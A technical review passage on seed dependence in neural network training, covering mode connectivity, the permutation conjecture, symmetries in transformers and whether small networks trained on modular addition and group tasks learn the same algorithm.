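Ly and Gong established the conditions for riddling only in the four-weight network. They fairly describe their results for larger networks as consistent with riddling. A flat curve could also appear if training amplified every tiny difference to about the same final size, as Kwok and colleagues' nearly identical curves for ResNet-20 suggest. Computer arithmetic has a smallest step, so no experiment can check whether the mixing continues at every scale. The tests on larger networks do show that, in several kinds of network, ordinary precision isn't enough to predict the outcome. These tests didn't include language-model pretraining. The effect largely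 disappeared at low learning rates, although in most settings the networks then trained less well.

### One commitment or several

A run might also commit repeatedly, once for each thing it learns. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study a case in which this can happen, a linear network with three layers and weight decay. If the three layers share the work equally, the loss for a feature of strength $s$ that the network has learned to strength $\hat{s}$ is

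$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\hat{s})^2 + \tfrac{3\gamma}{2}\,\hat{s}^{2/3},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay. Near $\hat{s} = 0$ the second term rises more steeply than the first one falls, however small $\gamma$ is. A run that hasn't learned the feature is therefore stuck behind a barrier, and needs noise to carry it over. With two layers the penalty is only $\gamma\hat{s}$, and there is no such barrier.

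Ersoy and Wiesner trained such a network, with 170 weights, to learn two features. Runs that started with one feature already learned took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the other. Runs that started with neither took more than 7,000 passes to learn the first feature and more than 10,000 to learn both. The waiting time grew exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts.

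But these runs were stuck because Ersoy and Wiesner had started them from networks trained under stronger weight decay. From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 passes. The experiment shows that a series of separate transitions can happen, but not that it happens in ordinary training. Also, in this model, runs with different seeds would differ only in when they learned each feature, unless training stopped early.

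Overall, the evidence fits a run's outcome becoming fixed in stages better than it fits a single early event. The best evidence for a single event is that small image networks settle early into one connected region, but Kwok and colleagues found that copies with no barrier between them still had measurably different activations. In Yang's autoencoders, the ranking of features kept changing long after the first structure appeared, and the modular-addition networks acquired their main ability thousands of steps after memorising the training data.

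This weakens the hope that, if training is highly path dependent, developers could inspect a model early and rely on the result. A check made after 5% of training might correctly predict the region of weights where the run will finish, but not the features the model will have. The timing is even less certain for language models, because these experiments disturb them only during fine-tuning and so don't show when any part of a pretraining run's outcome becomes fixed.

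## Whether two runs coincide once symmetries are removed

Reordering neurons can by itself create a loss barrier. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons, input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. A copy with the neurons swapped has input weights (−1, 1) and also computes $|x|$. But averaging the two networks' weights gives input weights (0, 0), so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

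The network a fraction $t$ of the way from one network to the other outputs $|1-2t|\,|x|$. If the target is $|x|$ and the inputs have an average square of 1, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. The barrier is therefore 1, as large as the error of a network that always outputs zero. Swapping the copy's neurons back makes the two sets of weights identical, which removes the barrier.

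Separately trained networks differ in more than the order of their neurons, so some barrier may remain after the best reordering. When little or none remains, researchers call the networks linearly mode connected.

### The permutation conjecture

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent in sufficiently wide networks can have their neurons permuted so that no barrier remains on the line between any two solutions. Once permuted, these solutions would lie in a single region of low loss, or basin.

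Their evidence was mostly indirect. In a statistical test, they found no difference between the barriers separating independently trained networks and those separating one network from shuffled copies of itself. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, objected that the test would give the same result if there were several kinds of solution with barriers between all of them, so a direct test has to find the reordering.

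Their main method, weight matching, looks for the order of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's:

1. Hold the order of the neurons fixed in every layer except one.
2. Score each possible pair of neurons in that layer, one from each network, by the inner product of their incoming weights plus the inner product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder the layer to match.
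4. Move to another layer, and repeat until no layer changes.

In the two-neuron example, a pair scores 0 in the existing order and 2 when matched crosswise, so the method undoes the swap. Step 3 is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job, and fast exact algorithms exist for it. But Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard when there are more than two layers of weights, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution unless P equals NP. Weight matching always stops, but it may stop at an order that isn't the best.

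The method needs no data and runs in seconds or minutes. It removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on handwritten digits. It also removed the barrier between ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but only when Ainsworth and colleagues made them much wider than normal. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

It also failed early in training, for VGG networks on handwritten digits, and for some unsuitable learning rates. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of small networks that no permutation can connect, which shows that connectivity depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the architecture. The pair doesn't contradict the conjecture, because neither network came from ordinary training.

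These failures don't disprove the conjecture, because a better permutation might exist. The digit network has about $10^{3498}$ permutations and ResNet-50 about $10^{55109}$, far too many to check. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected permutations were only part of the explanation, since narrow networks had similar training curves but remained unconnected.

### Wide networks can connect without matching

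*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that very wide networks can connect without any reordering. This weakens one explanation for the effect of width, that wider layers offer more permutations to choose from. The study widened VGG-11 by a factor of 16 and ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, and trained pairs of each on CIFAR-10. Averaging the weights of a pair without matching lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for VGG-11 and 2.7 for ResNet-20, compared with 7.0 and 5.1 after weight matching. These are averages over only three pairs and vary a good deal, but matching clearly wasn't necessary.

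The opening example shows how this can happen if the network has two spare neurons. Suppose one run computes $|x|$ with neurons 1 and 2, another computes it with neurons 3 and 4, and each run's unused weights are zero. In the averaged network, all four neurons have half their original input and output weights. Each pair therefore contributes $|x|/4$, and the network outputs $|x|/2$, which has the right shape but the wrong scale.

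In a classifier, halving all the output scores doesn't change which class scores highest, and a single rescaling can correct the loss. Ito and colleagues applied such a correction before reporting that the loss barrier was close to zero. They found that only a small share of neurons in their wide networks were active, and the active neurons in two runs overlapped little. Each network's weights also nearly cancelled the other's activity. The averaged network therefore behaved like an ensemble, which averages the outputs of two separate models.

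The effect depends on weight decay, which encourages networks to use few neurons. Most of Ito and colleagues' experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. With 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. Ainsworth and colleagues used an intermediate value, 0.0005, so it is unclear how much this effect contributed to their success with wide networks. Anyone testing the conjecture at large widths should also measure the barrier without matching and after a random reordering.

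### Rotations and other symmetries in transformers

Permutations are a small part of a transformer's symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also allows a rotation of the residual stream. It compares attention heads through the weight products that determine their behaviour, so a change of basis inside a head does not affect the comparison.

The paper compares several ways to match two networks. Activation matching pairs parts that respond similarly to the same data, and weight matching compares only the weights. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching result and improves it by training. At each step, it transforms one network without changing its function, averages it with the other in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the averaged network's loss on training data, and adjusts the transformation to lower that loss.

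The experiments used vision transformers (which classify images) with four seeds, and two small GPT-2-style language models. All had six layers. The table gives the loss barrier on test data.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
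| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations removed a small barrier between the vision models, but a barrier of 0.41 remained between the language models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the worst network on the line between the language models gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the endpoints would suggest. With only one pair of language models, it is hard to know how typical this is.

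Learned matching directly lowers the quantity researchers use to judge it. This is legitimate when the question is whether a suitable transformation exists, but the search is very flexible. In the vision models, the rotation alone has 32,640 adjustable numbers. A useful control would be to test whether the method can also connect networks known to solve a task in different ways.

Many recent language models have fewer symmetries than described above because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that this leaves much less freedom to change basis between queries and keys. A change of basis must give the same result whether it comes before or after the position-dependent rotation, so it can only rotate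 and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free parameters falls from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding does not affect the freedom to change basis between values and outputs.

They used this result to match attention heads in two stages, first pairing the heads and then finding the best change of basis within each pair. In six-layer models where only the first attention layer differed between runs, the first stage alone left 41–96% of the original barrier, while both stages together left about 7–12%.

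When Tran and colleagues trained every layer from new starting weights, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They tried many head orderings and seeds but did not find it on ImageNet or on three larger text datasets, including WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex as models and datasets grow.

Another possibility is that their matching was too limited. As described, it uses only the weights and doesn't rotate the residual stream. Matching with both limits also leaves large barriers in the small language models above. Their negative result is therefore weak evidence that large transformers learn different solutions, and the 0.41 barrier is the better guide for small language models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes linear connectivity as typically failing on raw weights but often emerging after accounting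 for symmetries. No one has yet shown that it emerges in language models trained from scratch at realistic sizes.

### Copies that matching fails to reconnect

The most direct evidence against the conjecture is that weight matching did not lower the barrier between the copies that Kwok and colleagues split early in training. If early instability had only reordered the neurons, undoing the reordering should have lowered the barrier.

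A better permutation may exist, but Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely. Weight matching usually lowers the barrier somewhat between networks with different starting weights, even when a method that uses more compute lowers it further. So it would be odd for weight matching to fail completely on two networks that started almost identical.

This argument has some force, but the test had two weaknesses. The conjecture concerns sufficiently wide networks, and the tested networks were far smaller than the widened ResNets that matching can connect. The standard search also starts from the existing order. For copies of one network, that order may be better than any nearby alternative, so the search could stop there and miss a much better one further away.

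A fairer test would repeat the experiment with much wider networks and learned matching. If the method connected independent runs but not copies split early in training, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture at that width, because the copies are also ordinary solutions of gradient descent. Researchers could check the search on a case with a known answer by shuffling one network's neurons, changing its weights by as much as the copies' weights differ, and seeing whether the method recovers the original order.

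To rule out a better permutation, researchers would need to prove a lower bound on the barrier over all permutations. Tran and colleagues note that there is generally no way to certify that a match is the best one. In very small networks, researchers could try every permutation. A network with two hidden layers of six neurons each has 518,400, few enough to check for many pairs of seeds.

Comparing outputs is an easier way to rule out an exact symmetry between two networks. If they disagree on even one input, no parameter symmetry maps one onto the other, though there might still be no loss barrier between them.

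### Networks designed to have no permutation symmetry

Another way to test the role of permutations is to remove the permutation symmetry before training. If neurons are no longer interchangeable, the same neuron might learn the same function in separate runs, and the networks could connect without first matching their neurons.

Lim and colleagues tried this in 2024 by fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values and training only the rest. The choice of fixed weights differs from neuron to neuron but is the same in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this and several similar designs as

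$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D\odot W,$$

where $W$ holds the trainable weights, $F$ holds fixed values, and $D$ multiplies each trainable weight by a fixed number. Setting an entry of $D$ to zero prevents that weight from being trained. Swapping two neurons' trainable weights now generally changes the function, because $F$ and $D$ stay where they are.

A neuron's behaviour matters only on the inputs it receives. Bürgin and colleagues therefore study the functions each neuron can compute on those inputs, and the smallest weights it needs for each function. They call neurons identifiable if independent runs consistently give them the same features.

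In a version of one of their examples, the four inputs always take the form $(a, \varepsilon a, b, \varepsilon b)$, so the data have only two independent quantities. Neuron 1 is connected to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 to the second and third. If $\varepsilon = 1$, each neuron can get either $a$ or $b$ with a weight of 1. One run can therefore use neuron 1 for $a$ and neuron 2 for $b$, and another run can do the reverse without needing larger weights.

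If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neuron 1 still reads $a$ with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to read $b$, and the reverse holds for neuron 2. Assigning $a$ to neuron 1 and $b$ to neuron 2 gives a total squared weight of 2, and the opposite assignment gives 200. Weight decay strongly favours the first, so different runs should usually agree. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the second assignment is impossible.

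Real inputs often resemble the first case, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, as are activations in hidden layers. A neuron that lacks one input can get nearly the same information from others. Many assignments of features to neurons are therefore almost equally good, even though no exact permutation symmetry is left.

Large fixed values in $F$ can separate the neurons more effectively. Each neuron starts from its own fixed function, and taking over another neuron's job requires enough trainable weight to cancel the difference. For random fixed values, Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest difference between two neurons scales at worst roughly as

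$$\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k},$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons and $k$ the number of independent directions in the data. With 64 neurons, the factor $m^{-2/k}$ is about 0.02 for two directions and 0.77 for 32. Simple data therefore leave some neurons nearly interchangeable.

Their experiments broadly agree with this. On handwritten digits, fully connected networks with Lim and colleagues' design were connected to each other without matching when the fixed values were large. When those values were zero, the permutation symmetry was still formally absent, but the barrier was high, and matching lowered it about as well as in ordinary networks. Large fixed values also helped ResNets on CIFAR-10, but less.

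With artificial data and 64 neurons, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points for two directions, 15.7 for eight and 6.1 for 32. Each figure comes from two pairs of networks.

However, large fixed values limit what a neuron can learn without large weights, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that some target functions become hard to approximate if training can change the neurons only slightly. The runs also agree partly because, by design, they all share the same large fixed component. This agreement could make findings about individual neurons easier to reuse, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks would agree after matching.

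Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, instead target the rotational symmetry inside attention. They add random, untrained biases to the queries and values and redraw them for each batch. These biases give the head a preferred direction. In transformers with 124 million parameters, this improved the performance of simple, memory-efficient optimisers, in some cases enough to match more complex ones. It also let individual heads amplify meaningful classes of tokens.

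Silverstein and colleagues' results concern how well a model trains and how easily people can interpret it. A preferred direction could also make seeds easier to compare if every run used the same one. However, Bürgin and colleagues show that removing an exact symmetry may leave many nearly equivalent solutions.

### Zero barriers and shared mechanisms

A zero barrier means that every weighted average of two networks performs about as well as the networks themselves, so there is no region of high loss on the line between them. This is useful for merging models, but it doesn't establish that the networks agree on individual inputs. Kwok and colleagues think such disagreements explain why their connected networks still had different activations.

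Nor does it establish that the networks work in the same way. Consider the two exclusive-or networks from the first section, which agree on the training inputs but not elsewhere. Place both in a network with four hidden neurons, one using neurons 1 and 2 and the other using neurons 3 and 4. A fraction $t$ of the way between them, the output is

$$(1-t)^2 f_A(x) + t^2 f_B(x).$$

On the training inputs, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are equal, so the output is correct apart from its scale. After rescaling, the barrier is zero along the whole line, even though the two networks use different mechanisms and share no active neurons.

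A zero barrier is better evidence of a shared mechanism when the networks have few unused neurons, need no rescaling, and connect only after their neurons are matched. Researchers can then test directly whether paired neurons respond to the same inputs and whether removing either one causes the same errors.

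## Whether small networks learn the same algorithm

Networks joined by a path of low loss may still solve a task in different ways. For a few simple tasks, researchers can work out the full algorithm a trained network uses, so they can compare the algorithms learned in different training runs. The best-studied of these tasks is addition modulo $p$, which means adding two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and keeping the remainder after division by $p$.

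### Addition with angles

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer solved this task with trigonometry. It turned each number $n$ into the angle $2\pi kn/p$, where the whole number $k$ is called a frequency. Adding the numbers then amounts to adding the angles, and passing $p$ amounts to completing a full turn. The network's score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

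summed over the frequencies it uses. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer and, if $p$ is prime, less than 1 at all the others. For example, $5+4$ modulo 7 is 2, and the scores are as follows.

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

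One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, with a lead of 0.38. Two frequencies give a lead of 1.6, and all three give 3.5. Higher frequencies repeat these cosines, so only $(p-1)/2$ are distinct.

The three frequency columns contain the same numbers in a different order, because multiplying $a$, $b$ and $c$ by the same nonzero number swaps the frequencies but keeps $a+b=c$ true. So if a network trains on every pair of numbers, no frequency fits the data better than another. Training on a random subset of the pairs breaks this symmetry slightly. The symmetry is in the data, not the weights, so networks with different frequencies can get every answer right and still give different scores to the wrong answers.

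### How a neuron acquires its frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every number $j$. After training, these weights followed two cosine curves with the same frequency $k$:

$$\alpha\cos(\omega j+\phi) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\cos(\omega j+\psi), \qquad \omega = 2\pi k/p.$$

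The output phase $\psi$ was always twice the input phase $\phi$. The reason is easiest to see in a neuron that squares its input, which is the simplification He and colleagues use in their theory. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the neuron receives

$$\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\cos(\omega y+\phi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x+y)}{2}+\phi\big).$$

Squaring the last factor doubles its angle to $\omega(x+y)+2\phi$. Output weights with phase $2\phi$ then turn it into a score of $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$ for answer $j$, as the method requires. The neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on $\phi$, but these cancel if the neurons with that frequency have evenly spread phases.

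The factor containing $x-y$ doesn't cancel. When all frequencies are present, it adds false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$, half as high as the true peak. For $3+5$ modulo 23, the highest score is at 8, with lower peaks at 6 and 10.

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now be the input and output strengths of one frequency in one neuron, and let $D = 2\phi-\psi$ be its phase mismatch. While all the weights are small, they follow

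$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the bracket, but their equations for the separate phases give a plus.) Each frequency in each neuron grows independently of the rest. It grows faster as its mismatch shrinks towards zero. If the mismatch starts above 90 degrees, the frequency loses strength at first.

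Small differences in starting strength also become large. Suppose that several frequencies have no mismatch and that $\alpha=\sqrt{2}\,\beta$ for each. Then $1/\beta$ falls at the same constant rate, $2p$, for all of them. If one frequency starts at $\beta = 0.0011$ and another at 0.0010, the first is only 10% larger at the start, but it is about ten times larger by the time it reaches 0.1, when the second is at about 0.01.

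He and colleagues prove that when all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, one comes to dominate, and with high probability it is the one with the smallest initial mismatch. The proof compares solutions of the same equations from different starting points. For unequal starting strengths, the evidence is numerical and shows that a larger initial strength and a smaller mismatch both help a frequency dominate.

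The theory assumes squared activations, small starting weights and training on every pair, but the ReLU network developed the same pattern under AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In another run, He and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs. The frequencies already competed in this way while the network was memorising its training examples, and weight decay later removed the losing frequencies. A neuron's role may therefore be largely settled well before the network can generalise.

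All 11 frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons, with about 47 neurons each. The seed therefore determines which frequency a particular neuron has, but not which frequencies the network has. Having many neurons per frequency may also be one reason matching works better in wide networks. With about 47 phases spread around a circle, nearly every neuron has a close counterpart in a retrain.

### Networks that use only some of the frequencies

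A narrow network might miss some frequencies. If each neuron picked one of the 11 frequencies independently and with equal probability, a network with 20 neurons would miss 1.6 of them on average, and one with 10 neurons would miss 4.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because neurons in a trained network affect one another as they grow.

To estimate how much missing frequencies raise the loss, He et al. constructed networks with 128 neurons instead of training them. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. Across different choices of four frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss was about half the average, so some sets are better than others, even though single frequencies are equally good.

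The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learned nearly all the frequencies. Adding another hidden layer, or a trainable vector for each input number, reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the number drops, but they prove that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, five random frequencies modulo 59 have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough.

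There are 118,755 ways to choose five of the 29 frequencies modulo 59. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns some of these sets into others, but counting those sets as the same still leaves 4,095 different kinds. If training resulted in a random set, two seeds would almost never produce the same one.

### Strong and weak universality in group tasks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each of them. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. Researchers train a network on some of the 14,400 pairs and test it on the rest. As *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out, the test pairs are new combinations of elements that also appear in training, so a network has to learn the rule to do well on them.

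In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) propose that networks solve such tasks using representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when $c=ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so each frequency $k$ corresponds to a representation.

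Of 50 networks trained on $S_5$ with different seeds, most used two of the group's six nontrivial basic representations, usually the sign and standard representations. The sign representation only records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation gives each rearrangement its own 4-by-4 matrix. Three others appeared less often, and one with 6-by-6 matrices never appeared, although up to about 6% of seeds could learn it and it could still plausibly be missed in 50 runs.

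The networks usually learned the sign representation first, but the order in which they learned the others varied. Networks trained on seven groups, with four seeds per group, used the same general method but learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality.

Unlike single frequencies modulo a prime, these representations aren't all interchangeable, so networks can be expected to learn some of them in more seeds than others. But efficiency doesn't fully explain which ones they learn. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another 4-by-4 representation, which performs better for the same total size of weights, yet networks learned it in fewer seeds than the standard one. This counts against the idea that training reliably finds the best solution, at least by that measure.

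*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiments on $S_5$ and on the corresponding task with six objects, but explained the networks differently. In their account, neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, such as all those that send position 5 to position 1.

A neuron can test whether a combination sends 5 to 1 by comparing the position where the first rearrangement sends 5 with the position that the second sends to 1. The combination sends 5 to 1 exactly when these positions are the same. The neuron gives each of the five possible positions a different value from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and reverses the signs for one of the inputs, so the two values cancel only if the positions match. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs. Twenty-five such tests, one for each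 pair of start and end positions, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

The two explanations overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Apart from a constant, the functions that record which position goes where span exactly the space of the standard representation, so both explanations are consistent with finding that this representation accounts for most of a neuron's activity. The explanations differ on how the network combines its inputs, and both teams supported their accounts by altering the networks. As with Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or networks, a disagreement between explanations needn't mean that the networks differ.

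Under both accounts, some parts could recur more reliably than others. For example, every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, networks may also differ in how they add the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied this in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The **clock** algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and finds the angle of their sum with identities such as

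$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

This requires the network to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention can do. The **pizza** algorithm instead averages the two points on the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify that line, which ReLU neurons can do without attention.

The pizza algorithm makes errors on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar errors. Networks reduce these errors by using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network,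 its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

The scores show which algorithm a network uses. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, they are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this to define a measure called distance irrelevance, which is lower the more the score depends on that difference. It was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. A good fit to an algorithm's formula is weaker evidence that a network uses that algorithm, because the clock formula explained 75% of the variance in the scores from a single circle in the pizza network, compared with 99% for the pizza formula.

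One experiment tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by mixing ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly uniform attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention used the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the clock, and some networks seemed to combine both methods. Because the mixture varied from run to run, the experiment mainly shows the effect of the architecture, not how often retrained networks with the same architecture would differ.

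The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. By a strict test, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm at which level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

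For a neuron with frequency 11 modulo 66, adding 6 to a number turns its angle by exactly one full turn, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, adding 6 leaves the angle 1/67 of a turn short of a full turn, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, which McCracken and colleagues call part of an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it.

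They support this with experiments on networks of one to four layers, across many settings and moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron followed a single sine curve, whether the network was a clock, a pizza or an ordinary network without attention. In most settings, replacing the neurons with fitted sine curves kept accuracy at 100%, though later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. They conjecture that approximate cosets also unite modular addition with Stander and colleagues' results on permutations, but they did not test the many kinds of group in between.

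This is good evidence for a common template, but the clock and the pizza still produce different scores and perform poorly on different inputs. Whether two networks have "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm we use.

| What has to match | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| Neurons with sine curves that together narrow down the answer | In nearly all the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
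| Clock or pizza | Depends strongly on the architecture; some networks seem to mix them |
| The set of frequencies or representations | All frequencies in a wide network with fixed inputs; otherwise it can vary with the seed |
| The frequency of a particular neuron | Varies with the starting weights |

A researcher needs at least the second row to predict which inputs will cause problems. To remove one frequency from a network, the researcher also needs to know which frequencies that network has. The template in the first row is mainly useful as a guide to what to look for in a retrained network.

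### Choosing a solution through the learning rule

If a network can learn several solutions, developers might choose one instead of leaving the choice to the seed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rule, which combines the method for computing each neuron's learning signal with the optimiser that turns the signal into weight changes. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer took part.

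If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, their effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The number of effective neurons is four when four neurons have equal weights, and two if two of those neurons have zero weights instead. Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154 effective neurons and left 84 nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the number of effective neurons rose to 254 and average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

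The cause is the balance between the gradient and weight decay. With the version of Adam used in the experiments, updates mostly shrink the weights of neurons with small gradients. Adjusting only the weight decay for each neuron had the same effect as equalising the gradients. But equalising the gradients while keeping the original balance between gradient and weight decay left the computation concentrated in fewer neurons.

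Outgoing weights alone can mislead, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons allows them to change without affecting the output. Sager and colleagues so also used a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. It rose from 34% to 81% of the neurons, a smaller change than in the main figures but still a large one.

The other optimisers gave similar results to Adam, with one exception:

| Learning rule | Share of neurons in effective use |
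|---|---|
| Adam | 60% |
| Seven others, including RMSProp, Lion, Muon and Shampoo | 47–61% |
| Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately | 99% |
| Adam with equalised gradients | 99% |

The share varied by only about 2 percentage points between seeds under Adam, so it depends far more on the training recipe than on the seed. It can also change after a network has learned the task. When Sager and colleagues equalised the gradients in such a network, the share rose above 95% within 300 passes through the data. Returning an equalised network to ordinary training lowered its share much more slowly, to about 72% after 30,000 passes.

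All the learning rules that led to generalisation produced the same broad Fourier method, and none produced the pizza algorithm. Networks trained with some other rules, including one that used only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training examples but had almost no success on new ones. The learning rule could also determine how many neurons a network used.

Networks that learned this same algorithm still differed in the details. Under ordinary training, the full sets of scores from two seeds had a correlation of only about 0.45, although both networks were almost always right. The ideal formula explained 57% of the variance in the scores, so the differences may lie largely in parts of the computation that researchers don't understand.

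Spreading the computation out made the equalised networks better at withstanding the loss of random neurons, but harder to prune and slower to learn a new task. After learning addition, they took 1,540 passes on average to learn subtraction, compared with 640 for ordinary networks. About two thirds of this difference came from the ordinary networks' nearly unused neurons, which could be used for the new task.

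Developers of such a network can therefore choose the outcome in several ways. The learning rule sets how many neurons take part, and the type of attention mechanism makes either the clock or the pizza algorithm more likely. Developers can also use the starting weights to select the frequencies. When He and colleagues gave each neuron a single frequency at the start, it largely kept that frequency during early training. But this requires knowing the possible solutions in advance.

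### How far these tasks can stand for language

For language, no one has a list of possible solutions comparable to the frequencies modulo $p$. If a retrained language model works differently, researchers may not be able to tell whether it uses another solution from the same family or a different algorithm.

Modular addition may also exaggerate the role of chance. Its frequencies are interchangeable because of an exact symmetry, whereas one way of predicting text is usually at least slightly better than another. A language model also has to do many tasks at once, which should leave fewer good solutions if Huh and colleagues' argument is right. But language offers many more chances for two approaches to be almost equally good. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models on practical tasks, so their results show that strong universality can fail but don't establish how often it does.

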